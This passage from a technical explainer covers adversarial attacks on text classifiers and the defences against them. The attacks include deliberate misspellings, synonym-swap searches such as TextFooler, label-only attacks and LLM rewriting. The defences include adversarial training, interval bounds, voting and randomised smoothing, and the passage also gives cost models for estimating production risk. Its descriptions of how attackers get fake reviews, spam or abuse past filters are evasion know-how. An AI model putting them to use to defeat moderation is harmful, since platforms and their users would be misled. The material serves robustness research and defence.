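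For text, the best-documented tactic is deliberate misspelling. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who identified it as a common way to get spam past email filters. Some insults in online comments are also respelled to evade filters. Raff and colleagues mention another tactic, the "good word" attack, described in 2005, in which spammers add words typical of legitimate mail.

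These misspellings fall between noise and an optimised attack. A spammer can guess without access to a filter that it checks for the name of a drug, and so can pick out some of the words that TextBugger finds by deleting words and reading scores. A test with random typos will probably underestimate the damage from such misspellings, because it spreads the errors over words that don't affect the classification. Testing with an optimised attack will probably overestimate the damage, since a spammer may guess wrongly or choose a spelling that the filter already detects.

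### Why the records may miss attacks

A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody attacks text classifiers. An incident enters a database only if someone notices it, and a fake review that passes a filter looks like any other published review. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. A phishing page that the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for better forensic methods.

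More recent papers haven't settled the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients, but relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one. For text, the label-only attacks on BERT show how effective random changes can be. Attackers may therefore be searching for changes that fool a classifier even if they don't use gradients.

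Another possible reason for the small number of cases, according to Grosse and colleagues, is that few systems give outsiders the access that the published attacks need. This explanation fits an internal news router better than a moderation queue, where users can keep submitting comments and see which ones appear.

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for specially hardened models, because criminals usually have easier options. But they expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies strengthen only their other defences. Automation may also change which methods attackers find worthwhile. In Bethany and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, rewriting each claim took 45 to 90 seconds, cost about 30 to 50 cents and required no human effort. An attacker with a current model may well need less money or fewer attempts.

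## Which defences work against noise, and which against attackers?

Training a classifier on random word swaps helps much less against an attacker than training it against the worst swaps. Jia and colleagues trained the same type of convolutional network on IMDB in three ways. Normal training used only the original reviews. Data augmentation added four random versions of each review from its perturbation set. Interval bound propagation trained the network against an estimate of the worst version in the whole set. They then ran the genetic attack on each network, using 1,000 test reviews and up to 40 generations.

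| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

A perfect attacker would reduce accuracy to a value between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, that range is less than one percentage point wide. For the augmented network it runs from 0.3% to 35.2%, so a better attack might reduce accuracy far more than the genetic attack did.

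### Training on random versions

A typical review has 10³¹ possible versions, so four random ones are a tiny sample. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 per review, but accuracy under attack stayed well below what interval bounds achieved. The augmented network remained vulnerable to attacks that changed many words at once, because random sampling rarely produces the combinations that an attacker finds.

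Augmentation did much better on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence. One model's accuracy under attack rose from 40.3% to 70.8% with augmentation, and to 73.7% with interval bounds. When a text has few possible versions, random training examples can cover a fair share of them.

Hauser and colleagues used a more targeted form of augmentation. During training, they used gradients to find the most important words in each text, up to 40% of the total, and replaced them with random neighbours from counter-fitted vectors. They favoured less similar neighbours because attacks do too. This cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than a third of a percentage point.

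Augmentation probably helps partly because it gives the classifier more labelled examples of rare words like those TextFooler inserts. In AG News, the words TextFooler replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, compared with 18 for the words it inserted.

In the same experiments, augmentation prevented most of the damage from random word swaps, but TextFooler still succeeded on about half of the texts. Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each test text, replaced 40% of the words at random (leaving out very common ones), and added up the classifier's scores. These swaps reduced accuracy on AG News from 94.6% to 87.9% for normally trained BERT, but only from 94.8% to 93.8% for BERT trained with augmentation.

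These were random swaps from a fixed list, so the result doesn't show that augmentation helps with users' typos or slang. That would require training examples with those errors.

### Training on adversarial examples

A more direct approach, adversarial training, adds texts that have fooled the classifier to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals with their correct labels, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly 100% of the added examples correctly, but it was no harder to fool with new examples that the genetic attack generated from test reviews.

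Later researchers used many more examples and generated them by attacking the classifier as it changed during training. Hauser and colleagues compared both options with their own random augmentation. The table gives training times and TextFooler's success rates against BERT.

| Training | Time, AG News | Success, AG News | Time, Yelp | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 minutes | 85.0% | 32 minutes | 90.5% |
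| Random augmentation | 5.6 hours | 52.4% | 9.1 hours | 29.8% |
| Adversarial examples collected once | 45 hours | 56.2% | 57 hours | 95.1% |
| Adversarial examples made during training | 160 hours | 34.5% | 108 hours | 59.5% |

Collecting adversarial examples once gave 103,026 extra texts for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp, but the extra texts didn't help on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the examples were weak training material because Yelp reviews are so easy to attack. Generating new examples throughout training worked best on AG News, though it took almost 30 times as long as random augmentation. On Yelp, they stopped that method before training had finished, so its 59.5% may understate what it can do.

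Other methods use gradients to avoid the slow search for words. One of them, ASCC, quickly finds harmful points in the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms, and trains the classifier on them. Most points in this region don't correspond to any word. In a comparison in *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), ASCC raised the share of IMDB reviews that withstood the genetic attack from 2.6% to 75.5% for a convolutional network. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to 84.8%.

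Adversarial training comes with no proof, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

### How interval bounds work

Interval bound propagation replaces each number inside a network with a range that covers every permitted version of the text. Take the two-word text "best films", in which "better" may replace "best" and "movies" may replace "films". Suppose that each word has a vector of two numbers, and that the classifier adds up the first numbers, subtracts the second numbers, and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. (All the values are invented.)

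| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| best | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| better | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| films | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| movies | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first position can hold "best" or "better", so its first number lies between 2.0 and 3.0 and its second between 0.2 and 0.5. For the second position, the ranges are 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4. Adding the positions gives a range of 2.5 to 3.6 for the first numbers and 0.3 to 0.9 for the second. The score can therefore never fall below

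2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6.

That is above zero, so no permitted swap can change the answer. The calculation doesn't check the four versions one by one, so it also works for a review with 10³¹ versions. In a real network, the same calculation is done at every layer. The lowest output of a weighted sum comes from taking the lowest inputs where the weights are positive and the highest inputs where they are negative.

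The bound of 1.6 is cautious, since the four real scores are 2.7, 2.0, 2.9 and 2.2, and the lowest is 2.0. The bound combines the first numbers of "better movies" with the second numbers of "best films", and no text has both. If the classifier subtracted a further 1.8 from every score, all four versions would still be positive, but the bound would be −0.2 and the proof would fail. Certified accuracy can therefore be lower than true accuracy against a perfect attacker.

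In a network with many layers this slack builds up, so the bounds are of little use for a normally trained network. Jia and colleagues therefore made the bound part of the training objective:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and κ sets the weight given to the worst case. Training starts with narrow ranges and widens them gradually. Using the full ranges from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. The network also learns to adjust its word vectors so that the ranges fit synonyms more tightly. Without that step, certified accuracy on the development reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

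### What interval bounds cost

Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Checking the finished network by computing the bounds took only five seconds for 1,000 reviews, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

A network with a proof for a text also withstands random swaps from the same lists, because the proof covers every version of the text that those swaps can produce. But the network still makes those extra mistakes when nobody is attacking it, and the proof doesn't cover typos or words outside the lists.

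Jia and colleagues found that giving all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them could never matter, would erase too much meaning. When they grouped words linked by chains of synonyms, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Bouri and colleagues limit how sharply the classifier's output can respond to its input. If a swap moves the input vector by δ, the output F changes by at most

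Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

M limits how fast the output changes with each number in the input, and T limits how fast that rate itself changes. An earlier method, GBM, penalised only M during training, while S-GBT penalises both. The penalty on T doesn't make the proof any tighter, because M already limits the rate everywhere and penalising it alone would be enough. Any advantage of S-GBT must therefore come from how the extra penalty affects training.

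The table shows their results for convolutional networks under the genetic attack. "Withstood" is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack failed to change.

| Training | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, withstood | Yahoo! Answers, unaltered | Yahoo! Answers, withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7% | 2.6% | 72.6% | 7.2% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 66.1% |
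| S-GBT | 79.4% | 83.0% | 63.3% | 89.0% |

Multiplying the two IMDB columns gives an accuracy under attack of about 69% for GBM and 66% for S-GBT. S-GBT scores highest on IMDB in the table only because the table leaves out texts that each network misclassified before the attack. On Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT stays ahead after the same calculation, by 56% to 48%.

Even that lead is uncertain. In Jia and colleagues' own test, about 93% of the initially correct reviews withstood the attack (75.0 out of 81), far above the 76.0% in this table. Some figures for the older methods may be shares of all texts rather than only the initially correct ones, which would make those methods look worse. Bouri and colleagues also call their results "certified robust accuracy", although the figures are based on failed attacks rather than proofs of robustness.

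### Voting over random versions

Randomness can also help after training, when the classifier receives a text. The system makes several random versions of the text, classifies each one and combines the scores. Misleading versions of a text are usually rare, so a random change to an adversarial example often produces a version that the classifier gets right.

Suppose a defence classifies many copies of a text, each with 40% of its words replaced at random, and takes a vote. If an attack depends on four swapped words, all four remain in only 13% (0.6⁴) of the copies. If it needs only one swap, that word remains in 60% of the copies, and the vote may well be wrong.

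Voting then amplifies whichever label most of the versions get. If 30% of the random versions get the wrong label, a majority vote over 25 of them is wrong about 2% of the time, but if 55% do, that rises to about 69%.

Hauser and colleagues added voting over eight random versions of each text to their augmented BERT classifiers. TextFooler's success rate fell from 52.4% to 3.9% on AG News and from 29.8% to 4.4% on Yelp. Compared with normally trained BERT, the full defence lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.7 points on both datasets.

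Voting works well only with the augmentation. Without it, voting reduced TextFooler's success on AG News to 10.3%, but the random swaps lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by almost seven points. Increasing the number of versions from four to 32 only raised the share of AG News attacks reversed from 92.1% to 93.0%. On Yelp, voting with eight versions reversed fewer attacks, about 85%. This fits the calculation above, because attacks that change only one or two words are more common on Yelp.

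Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, tried a wider range of random changes. Their system makes seven copies of each sentence in a review and changes five random words in each copy by correcting the spelling, substituting a synonym or dropping the word. It then takes a majority vote over all the copies. Accuracy rose from 6% to 79.2% on reviews altered by TextBugger and from 34% to 76.6% on those altered by DeepWordBug, both of which misspell words. Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 80%.

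This is weak evidence for the defence. Each attack supplied at most 100 reviews, so the margin of error is about ±8 points. Swenor and Kalita also appear to have prepared the attacks against one model and tested the defence on another. The second model might have classified many of the reviews correctly without any voting, but they don't report that control. Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings, dropping from 79% to 50% against BAE when they used ten copies per sentence instead of seven.

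### Attackers who know about the defence

Hauser and colleagues measured the 3.9% with an attack that didn't take the voting into account. TextFooler searched for texts that fooled the augmented classifier, and the vote was applied afterwards. An attacker targeting a deployed system would receive answers that already include the vote. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the defence to remain hard to beat, but they didn't test whether it would.

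A similar defence, RS&V, was given such a test. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* describes how it makes 25 versions of a news text, each with 60% of the words selected for random replacement. If the combined label from these versions differs from the classifier's original label, RS&V flags the text as adversarial and returns the combined label. The paper compares RS&V with a defence by Mozes and colleagues that replaces rare words with their most common synonyms.

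The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network on AG News. In the "unaware" columns, the attacks targeted the network alone, and in the "aware" columns they could query the whole defended system. HLA is an attack that uses only the labels the classifier outputs. Without a defence, accuracy under these attacks was between 25% and 44%.

| Attack | Common synonyms, unaware | Common synonyms, aware | RS&V, unaware | RS&V, aware |
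|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

The defence based on common synonyms lost 27 to 34 points once the attacks could query it, perhaps because an attack can avoid rare words. RS&V lost less than four points. Its scores fluctuate from one query to the next because it makes random choices, so a search method can't easily detect whether a word swap helped.

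But all five attacks were designed for classifiers that give the same answer every time. An attacker who knew about the voting could submit each version repeatedly and average the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of four points, averaging 16 of them reduces it to one point but takes 16 times as many queries. An attacker could also resubmit a promising text unchanged. If the vote goes wrong on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 40%. RS&V's results are therefore good evidence that it works against standard attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would work against an attack designed for it.

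### Turning the vote into a proof

Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of vote but adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack used. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives every word a list of up to 100 related words. It replaces each word in the text with a random entry from its list, classifies the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label.

The proof relies on synonyms having similar lists. If the lists for "best" and "better" share 95 of 100 words, then random versions of a review containing "best" are nearly the same collection as random versions of the review containing "better". Swapping the two words can't change the vote by much. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any of its permitted synonyms. For any permitted swaps in a text X, the share of random versions with a given label changes by at most

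q_X = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R),

where the product covers the words that the attacker may change. The answer is safe if the leading label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q_X.

Suppose 90% of the random versions are "positive" and 10% "negative", a lead of 80 points. With three replaceable words and an overlap of 0.95 each, q_X is 14.3%, so the lead has to exceed 28.5 points. With ten such words, q_X is 40.1% and the lead has to exceed just over 80 points, so the proof fails. For texts with many replaceable words, the proof therefore requires either longer shared lists or a larger lead.

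Longer lists also make the random versions less faithful to the original. For a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found the following trade-off:

| Maximum words per list | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Interval bounds reached 79.7% under the same rules, compared with 74.2% in Jia and colleagues' own test, which used different synonym lists. Smoothing also needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works with large models that interval bounds can't handle well. With BERT, its certified accuracy was 87.4%. On Amazon product reviews, however, smoothing certified only 24.9% of texts for the convolutional network, and interval bounds certified 14.0%.

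The guarantee is also statistical, because the system estimates the shares from a sample of random versions. A certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the owner can set that chance in advance.

### Typos, insertions and paraphrases

SAFER's proof covers only swaps from a known list of synonyms, so it doesn't cover attackers who add or misspell words. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to four types of change, with a different kind of random noise for each. For example, it shuffles words to defend against reordering, drops words at random to defend against deletion, and adds noise to the word vectors to defend against insertion. The table gives certified accuracy for BERT at the lowest noise setting.

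| Dataset | SAFER, swaps | Text-CRS, swaps | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

These percentages hold only for changes up to a given size. Certified accuracy falls as that limit grows, and past a certain point it drops abruptly to zero. Adding more noise extends the range but usually lowers accuracy. The proofs also take a lot of computation, since the tests used 100,000 random versions of each text to estimate the vote.

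Text-CRS also tested its defence on texts that had already fooled an undefended classifier. Across datasets and models, the defence gave a correct and certified answer for 79% of texts with inserted synonyms and 77% of those with deleted words. SAFER, which had no guarantee for either change, still labelled 72% and 67% of them correctly. Evidently a defence can give some protection against changes its proof doesn't cover, at least when the attacker hasn't adapted to the defence.

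The next table compares the defences by how their developers tested them and which changes they cover.

| Defence | Could the attacker adapt? | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Yes, and the proof holds for any attack | Listed word swaps |
| Augmentation with voting | To the augmentation, but not to the voting | Word swaps |
| RS&V | Yes, but only with standard attacks | Word swaps |
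| Voting with spelling correction | No | Word swaps, some misspellings |
| SAFER | The proof holds for any attack | Listed word swaps |
| Text-CRS | The proof holds for any attack within its limits | Swaps, reordering, insertion, deletion |

None of the proofs covers typos or paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues leave typos out of Text-CRS, arguing that spell checkers can easily correct them. This argument is less convincing for deliberate respellings, slang and names. Jia and colleagues say that interval bounds could handle typos in principle, but each word has many more possible misspellings than synonyms, which would widen the bounds. Paraphrases are harder still, because nobody can list all the ways to rewrite a review.

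Training against one type of change may do little to protect against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* on models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. The rerankers have the same basic design as a language model with a classification head, though none of the models tested are sentiment or topic classifiers. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against a reranker after different kinds of training. Simple edits insert, delete or swap letters and words, and gradient-guided swaps require white-box access.

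| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| On simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| On inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

Training on inserted text almost eliminated the attack that inserts an unrelated sentence but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Training on edits didn't reduce the insertion attack at all. Combining both with training on harmful changes to the word vectors gave useful protection against all three attacks without making search results worse. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores added little protection against any attack.

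The high success rates after training partly reflect the size of the attack, which could take up to 512 steps and test 256 versions at each step. Combined training raised the average number of steps for simple edits from 122 to 273, with failed attacks counted as 512. Tamber and colleagues found that the same models looked much more robust against smaller attacks, so a defence that appears to stop an attack may only slow it down.

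## How do noise tests and attack tests enter an estimate of production risk?

The owner of a classifier can combine both kinds of test in an estimate of the average loss per text:

expected loss = (1 − p) × eₙ × cₙ + p × eₐ × cₐ

Here p is the share of traffic that comes from attackers. The classifier's error rate is eₙ on everyone else's texts and eₐ on attackers' texts, and cₙ and cₐ are the average costs of those errors. The table applies the formula to the news router and the review filter from the section on attackers. All the numbers are invented, and an ordinary error costs one unit.

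| | News router | Review filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts from attackers | 0.01% | 2% |
| Error on ordinary texts | 6% | 6% |
| Error on attackers' texts | 90% | 80% |
| Cost of an error on an attacker's text | 1 | 5 |
| Loss from ordinary errors | 0.9999 × 0.06 = 0.0600 | 0.98 × 0.06 = 0.0588 |
| Loss from attacks | 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.0001 | 0.02 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.0800 |

In a million texts, the router makes about 60,000 ordinary errors and 90 errors on attackers' texts. Attacks on it nearly always work, but stopping all of them would help the owner less than a tenth as much as cutting the ordinary error rate from 6% to 5.9%. In the review filter, attacks cause 21% of the errors but 58% of the loss.

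The two losses are equal when

p = eₙcₙ / (eₙcₙ + eₐcₐ).

For the review filter, that is 0.06 / 4.06, or about 1.5%. For the router, it is 6.25%, which is 625 times the router's current share of attackers.

### Where each number comes from

The best source for eₙ is a random sample of real traffic that people have labelled by hand. Noise tests help predict how eₙ would change if the traffic changed. Suppose a classifier gets 4% of clean texts and 12% of texts with typos wrong, and a quarter of the traffic has typos. Then eₙ is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%. If a new phone app raised the share of texts with typos to 40%, eₙ would rise to 7.2%. This calculation works only if the noise in the test resembles the noise in the traffic, and uniform synonym swaps don't resemble it.

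An attack test gives eₐ, which is one minus the accuracy under attack. The attack success rate underestimates eₐ because it leaves out texts that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The test should also start from the kind of text that attackers write, because a filter's accuracy on fake reviews may differ a lot from its accuracy on all reviews.

Using one test's result in place of the other's makes the risk estimate badly wrong. If the review filter's owner assumed a 6% error rate on attackers' texts too, the estimated loss from attacks would be 0.006 instead of 0.08. If the owner used the attack result for ordinary texts, they would expect the filter to fail on four out of five honest reviews.

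The estimate also depends on how the owner counts attackers' texts. Suppose an attacker posts 50 versions of each fake review, and for 80% of the reviews one version gets past the classifier. The error rate is 80% per review but 1.6% per post. The owner can use either rate as eₐ if p is in the same unit. If p is the share of posts and eₐ is the rate per review, the estimate is 50 times too high. In the examples here, each message counts once toward p, however many versions the attacker tries.

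Neither the noise test nor the attack test measures p, the share of messages that are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, which gives a probable upper limit on p. If auditors check 3,000 messages and find no attacks, the owner can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. Confirming that p is as low as the router's 0.01% would take about 30,000 messages. The limit also assumes that auditors recognise attacks, which is hard with fluent fake reviews.

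### When does a more robust model pay?

Raff and colleagues built a similar cost model to decide whether a company should replace its normal classifier with a more robust one. They first posted it in 2023 and published it at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in 2025. A is the normal model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack beats the normal model and that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attackers' texts than on ordinary ones. The two models then cost the same when

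z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

(The published equation for unequal costs omits a z. This version follows from the paper's starting equation.)

When all errors count equally, the formula reduces to z = pA. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of texts come from attackers, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy. For the review filter, errors on attackers' texts count five times as much as other errors. If its normal model is 94% accurate and 2% of texts come from attackers, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points. For the news router, the limit is less than a hundredth of a point.

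This model underlies their advice that most companies don't need a robust classifier yet. They also write that a robust classifier helps most when the normal classifier is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, since pA grows with A.

Training costs make a robust model harder to justify. If it costs D more per prediction and all errors cost the same, it pays only when an error costs more than

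D / (pA − z).

Suppose robust training adds $50,000 and the model will classify ten million texts, so D, the added cost per text, is half a cent. With p at 1%, A at 95% and a loss of half a point in accuracy, each error must cost more than $1.11 for robust training to save money. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal amount of computation. That fits Hauser and colleagues' adversarial training on AG News, which took about 500 times as long as normal training. The estimate is far too high for training with interval bounds, which took two to four times as long as normal.

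Raff and colleagues' assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, because real attacks sometimes fail against normal models and succeed against robust ones. Jia and colleagues' results on IMDB provide measured error rates to use instead. Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% but raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 75.0%. If all errors count equally, the robust network has the lower expected loss only when more than 10.7% of reviews come from attackers. If errors on attackers' texts count five times as much, the threshold drops to 2.3%. Raff and colleagues' assumptions would put it at 1.9%, so for a filter with 2% of its traffic from attackers, the robust network has the lower expected loss under their assumptions but not under the measured rates. The calculation covers only attackers who swap listed synonyms.

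The same reasoning gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of accuracy. One point of accuracy on attackers' texts is worth

pcₐ / ((1 − p)cₙ)

points of accuracy on ordinary texts. For the review filter, this is about 0.1, so a defence that costs one ordinary point must gain about ten points under attack. For the router, it would have to gain 10,000 points, which is impossible.

### Attackers respond to the defence

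The model treats p as fixed, but attackers are more likely to attack when it is profitable. Suppose a seller gains $2 from each fake review that appears and spends $1 on each one submitted. At an 80% success rate, the seller makes an average of 60 cents per review submitted, but at 40% the seller loses 20 cents and may well stop. A defence that halves the success rate could therefore prevent far more than half of the loss, and a model with a fixed p leaves out that benefit. Deterrence is weaker against someone who posts abuse out of spite rather than for profit.

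A low p can also be misleading, because it may be low only while nobody has found a weakness or while other sites are easier to cheat. If word of a successful method spread and raised the review filter's p from 2% to 6%, its loss from attacks would triple to 0.24. Raff and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep robustness in their long-term plans.

Attackers can also reuse a text that gets past the classifier. If a seller posts one such review under 40 products, the owner can count 40 texts in p or multiply the cost of the first by 40, but doing both would count the reuse twice. Reuse also makes losses arrive in bursts. One filter might let through a few fake reviews every day, while another lets through none for months and then 10,000 in a weekend. Their average losses could be equal, so the average wouldn't show that the second filter's owner needs a plan for such a weekend.

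Raff and colleagues think the case for robust models is strongest for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. A cloud provider that sells one sentiment classifier to thousands of customers is one such company, and a text that fools the classifier may work against all of them.

### What to put in a test report

A useful test report states who the attacker is, what they see after each attempt, how many attempts they can make and which changes to the text count as valid attacks. It then gives the error rates with their uncertainty. The next table illustrates the main results for the review filter, again with invented numbers.

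| Measurement | How the testers obtained it | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages from attackers | Audit found 60 in 3,000 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| Ordinary error, with the noise found in real traffic | 120 wrong out of 2,000 honest reviews | 6.0% | 5.0% to 7.1% |
| Ordinary error, with twice as many typos | 150 wrong out of the same 2,000 | 7.5% | 6.4% to 8.7% |
| Error on fake reviews, unaltered | 30 wrong out of 300 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
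| Error on fake reviews under attack, labels only, 50 tries | 240 valid errors out of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

The classifier mislabels 10% of unaltered fake reviews, and an attacker gets those 30 past it without searching for changes. The attack test's 240 errors include these 30, so the attack success rate is 210 out of the 270 reviews the classifier had labeled correctly, or 78%.

An altered review is "valid" if human readers confirm that it still promotes the product. If the filter accepted 264 altered reviews but readers found that 24 no longer promoted the product, those 24 wouldn't count, because they would be useless to the seller. The attack should then continue on those 24 texts. Randomly altered texts need the same check.

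With these intervals, the loss from ordinary errors is about 0.05 to 0.07, and the loss from attacks is about 0.06 to 0.11. Uncertainty about the cost ratio has a larger effect. If an error on an attacker's text costs two to ten times as much as an ordinary error, the loss from attacks could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.16, even if every other number is exact. An owner who wants a better estimate should therefore start by finding out how much a published fake review costs.

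The intervals reflect only the limited number of texts in each sample, not the possibility that a better attack could fool the filter on more than 84% of fake reviews. They also assume that the texts are independent. If the 60 attacks in the audit came from three sellers, the uncertainty about p is much larger than the table shows.

For a classifier built on a prompted language model, the report should also show how often the label changes when testers submit the same text again.

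### What official guidance asks for

NIST supports much of this approach but doesn't set a pass mark. In its guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues say researchers should test a defence with attacks designed to beat it. They cite a study by Tramèr and others that broke 13 published defences this way. They also want researchers to measure accuracy and robustness together, because a defence can improve one while reducing the other.

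Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, since that depends on the use. They think testing before deployment can prevent many attacks and make the rest too much trouble for some attackers. But most defences haven't been proven to work, so organisations may also need protection that doesn't depend on the model.

NIST is still preparing a more practical document on security controls for predictive AI, the category that includes sentiment and topic classifiers. It issued a draft outline in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). One of the outline's two example systems screens job applicants' résumés, so outsiders write the input, as they do for a review filter. Under the outline, developers would keep their list of threats up to date, and organisations would hold back any model that misses their own quality targets, which can include resistance to known attacks. Models would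 also be checked for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes and at regular intervals, with automated monitoring for evasion attempts in between.

The outline leaves the targets to each organisation and gives no method for calculating them. It was also only a basis for discussion. In October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline as its text on predictive systems. The new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government documents.

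The draft successor to NIST's 2025 guide, released for comment in November 2026, focuses on attacks on AI agents rather than text classifiers. But the advice to keep testing gained theoretical support in June, when NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in favour of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### A stronger model or a better system?

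Rate limits, hidden scores and human review can all reduce the loss from attacks without a change to the model. The table compares them for the review filter under these invented assumptions:

- A stronger model halves the error on attackers' texts to 40% but raises ordinary error to 7%.
- A rate limit cuts the number of tries per fake review from 50 to ten. If each try has a 3.2% chance of success, 50 tries succeed 80% of the time and ten succeed 28% of the time.
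- Moderators check the 10% of reviews about which the filter is least confident, at a cost of 0.2 units each. They catch half of the errors on attackers' texts and a fifth of the ordinary errors.

| Change | Loss from ordinary errors | Loss from attacks | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | 0.139 |
| Hidden scores | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | 0.139 |
| Stronger model | 0.069 | 0.040 | – | 0.109 |
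| Human review | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.107 |
| Rate limit | 0.059 | 0.028 | – | 0.087 |
| Rate limit and human review | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.081 |

Hiding scores gains nothing here because the 80% comes from a test in which the attackers never saw scores and learned only whether a review appeared. Elsewhere, hiding scores takes little effort and removes the easiest way to search for attacks, but Guo and colleagues' label-only attacks show that it is a weak defence on its own. It also fails if attackers can buy access to the same classifier and read its scores.

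The rate limit looks best, but its benefit depends on whether attackers can get around it. At ten tries per account, a seller with five accounts has 50 tries again. Raff and colleagues suggest making it harder to gain access than to fool the model, for example by requiring a credit card at sign-up. Such barriers also put off honest users, an effect the table leaves out. Ten tries may also be enough for a capable attacker, as they sometimes were in Bethany and colleagues' tests.

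Human review works best when the classifier assigns low confidence to the texts that fool it. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, when confidence in the new label is often still low. Alzantot and colleagues' altered film review, for example, ended at 59.8% "positive", so a rule that sent everything below 70% to a moderator would have caught it. An attacker who can see the scores can keep changing the text until it clears the threshold, but one who sees only labels can't tell how close it is. Hiding the scores can therefore make human review more effective, even if it does little by itself.

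The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sends its uncertain cases to analysts in this way. According to Vassilev and colleagues, 100 of 4,600 such cases (2.2%) were adversarial examples. This is a share of the uncertain cases, not of all traffic, so it is not an estimate of p.

In the news router, the same human review would add 0.020 to the total loss and prevent only about 0.012, nearly all of it from ordinary errors. The stronger model would be worse still, since it would add 0.01 to the loss from ordinary errors and prevent less than 0.0001 of the loss from attacks.

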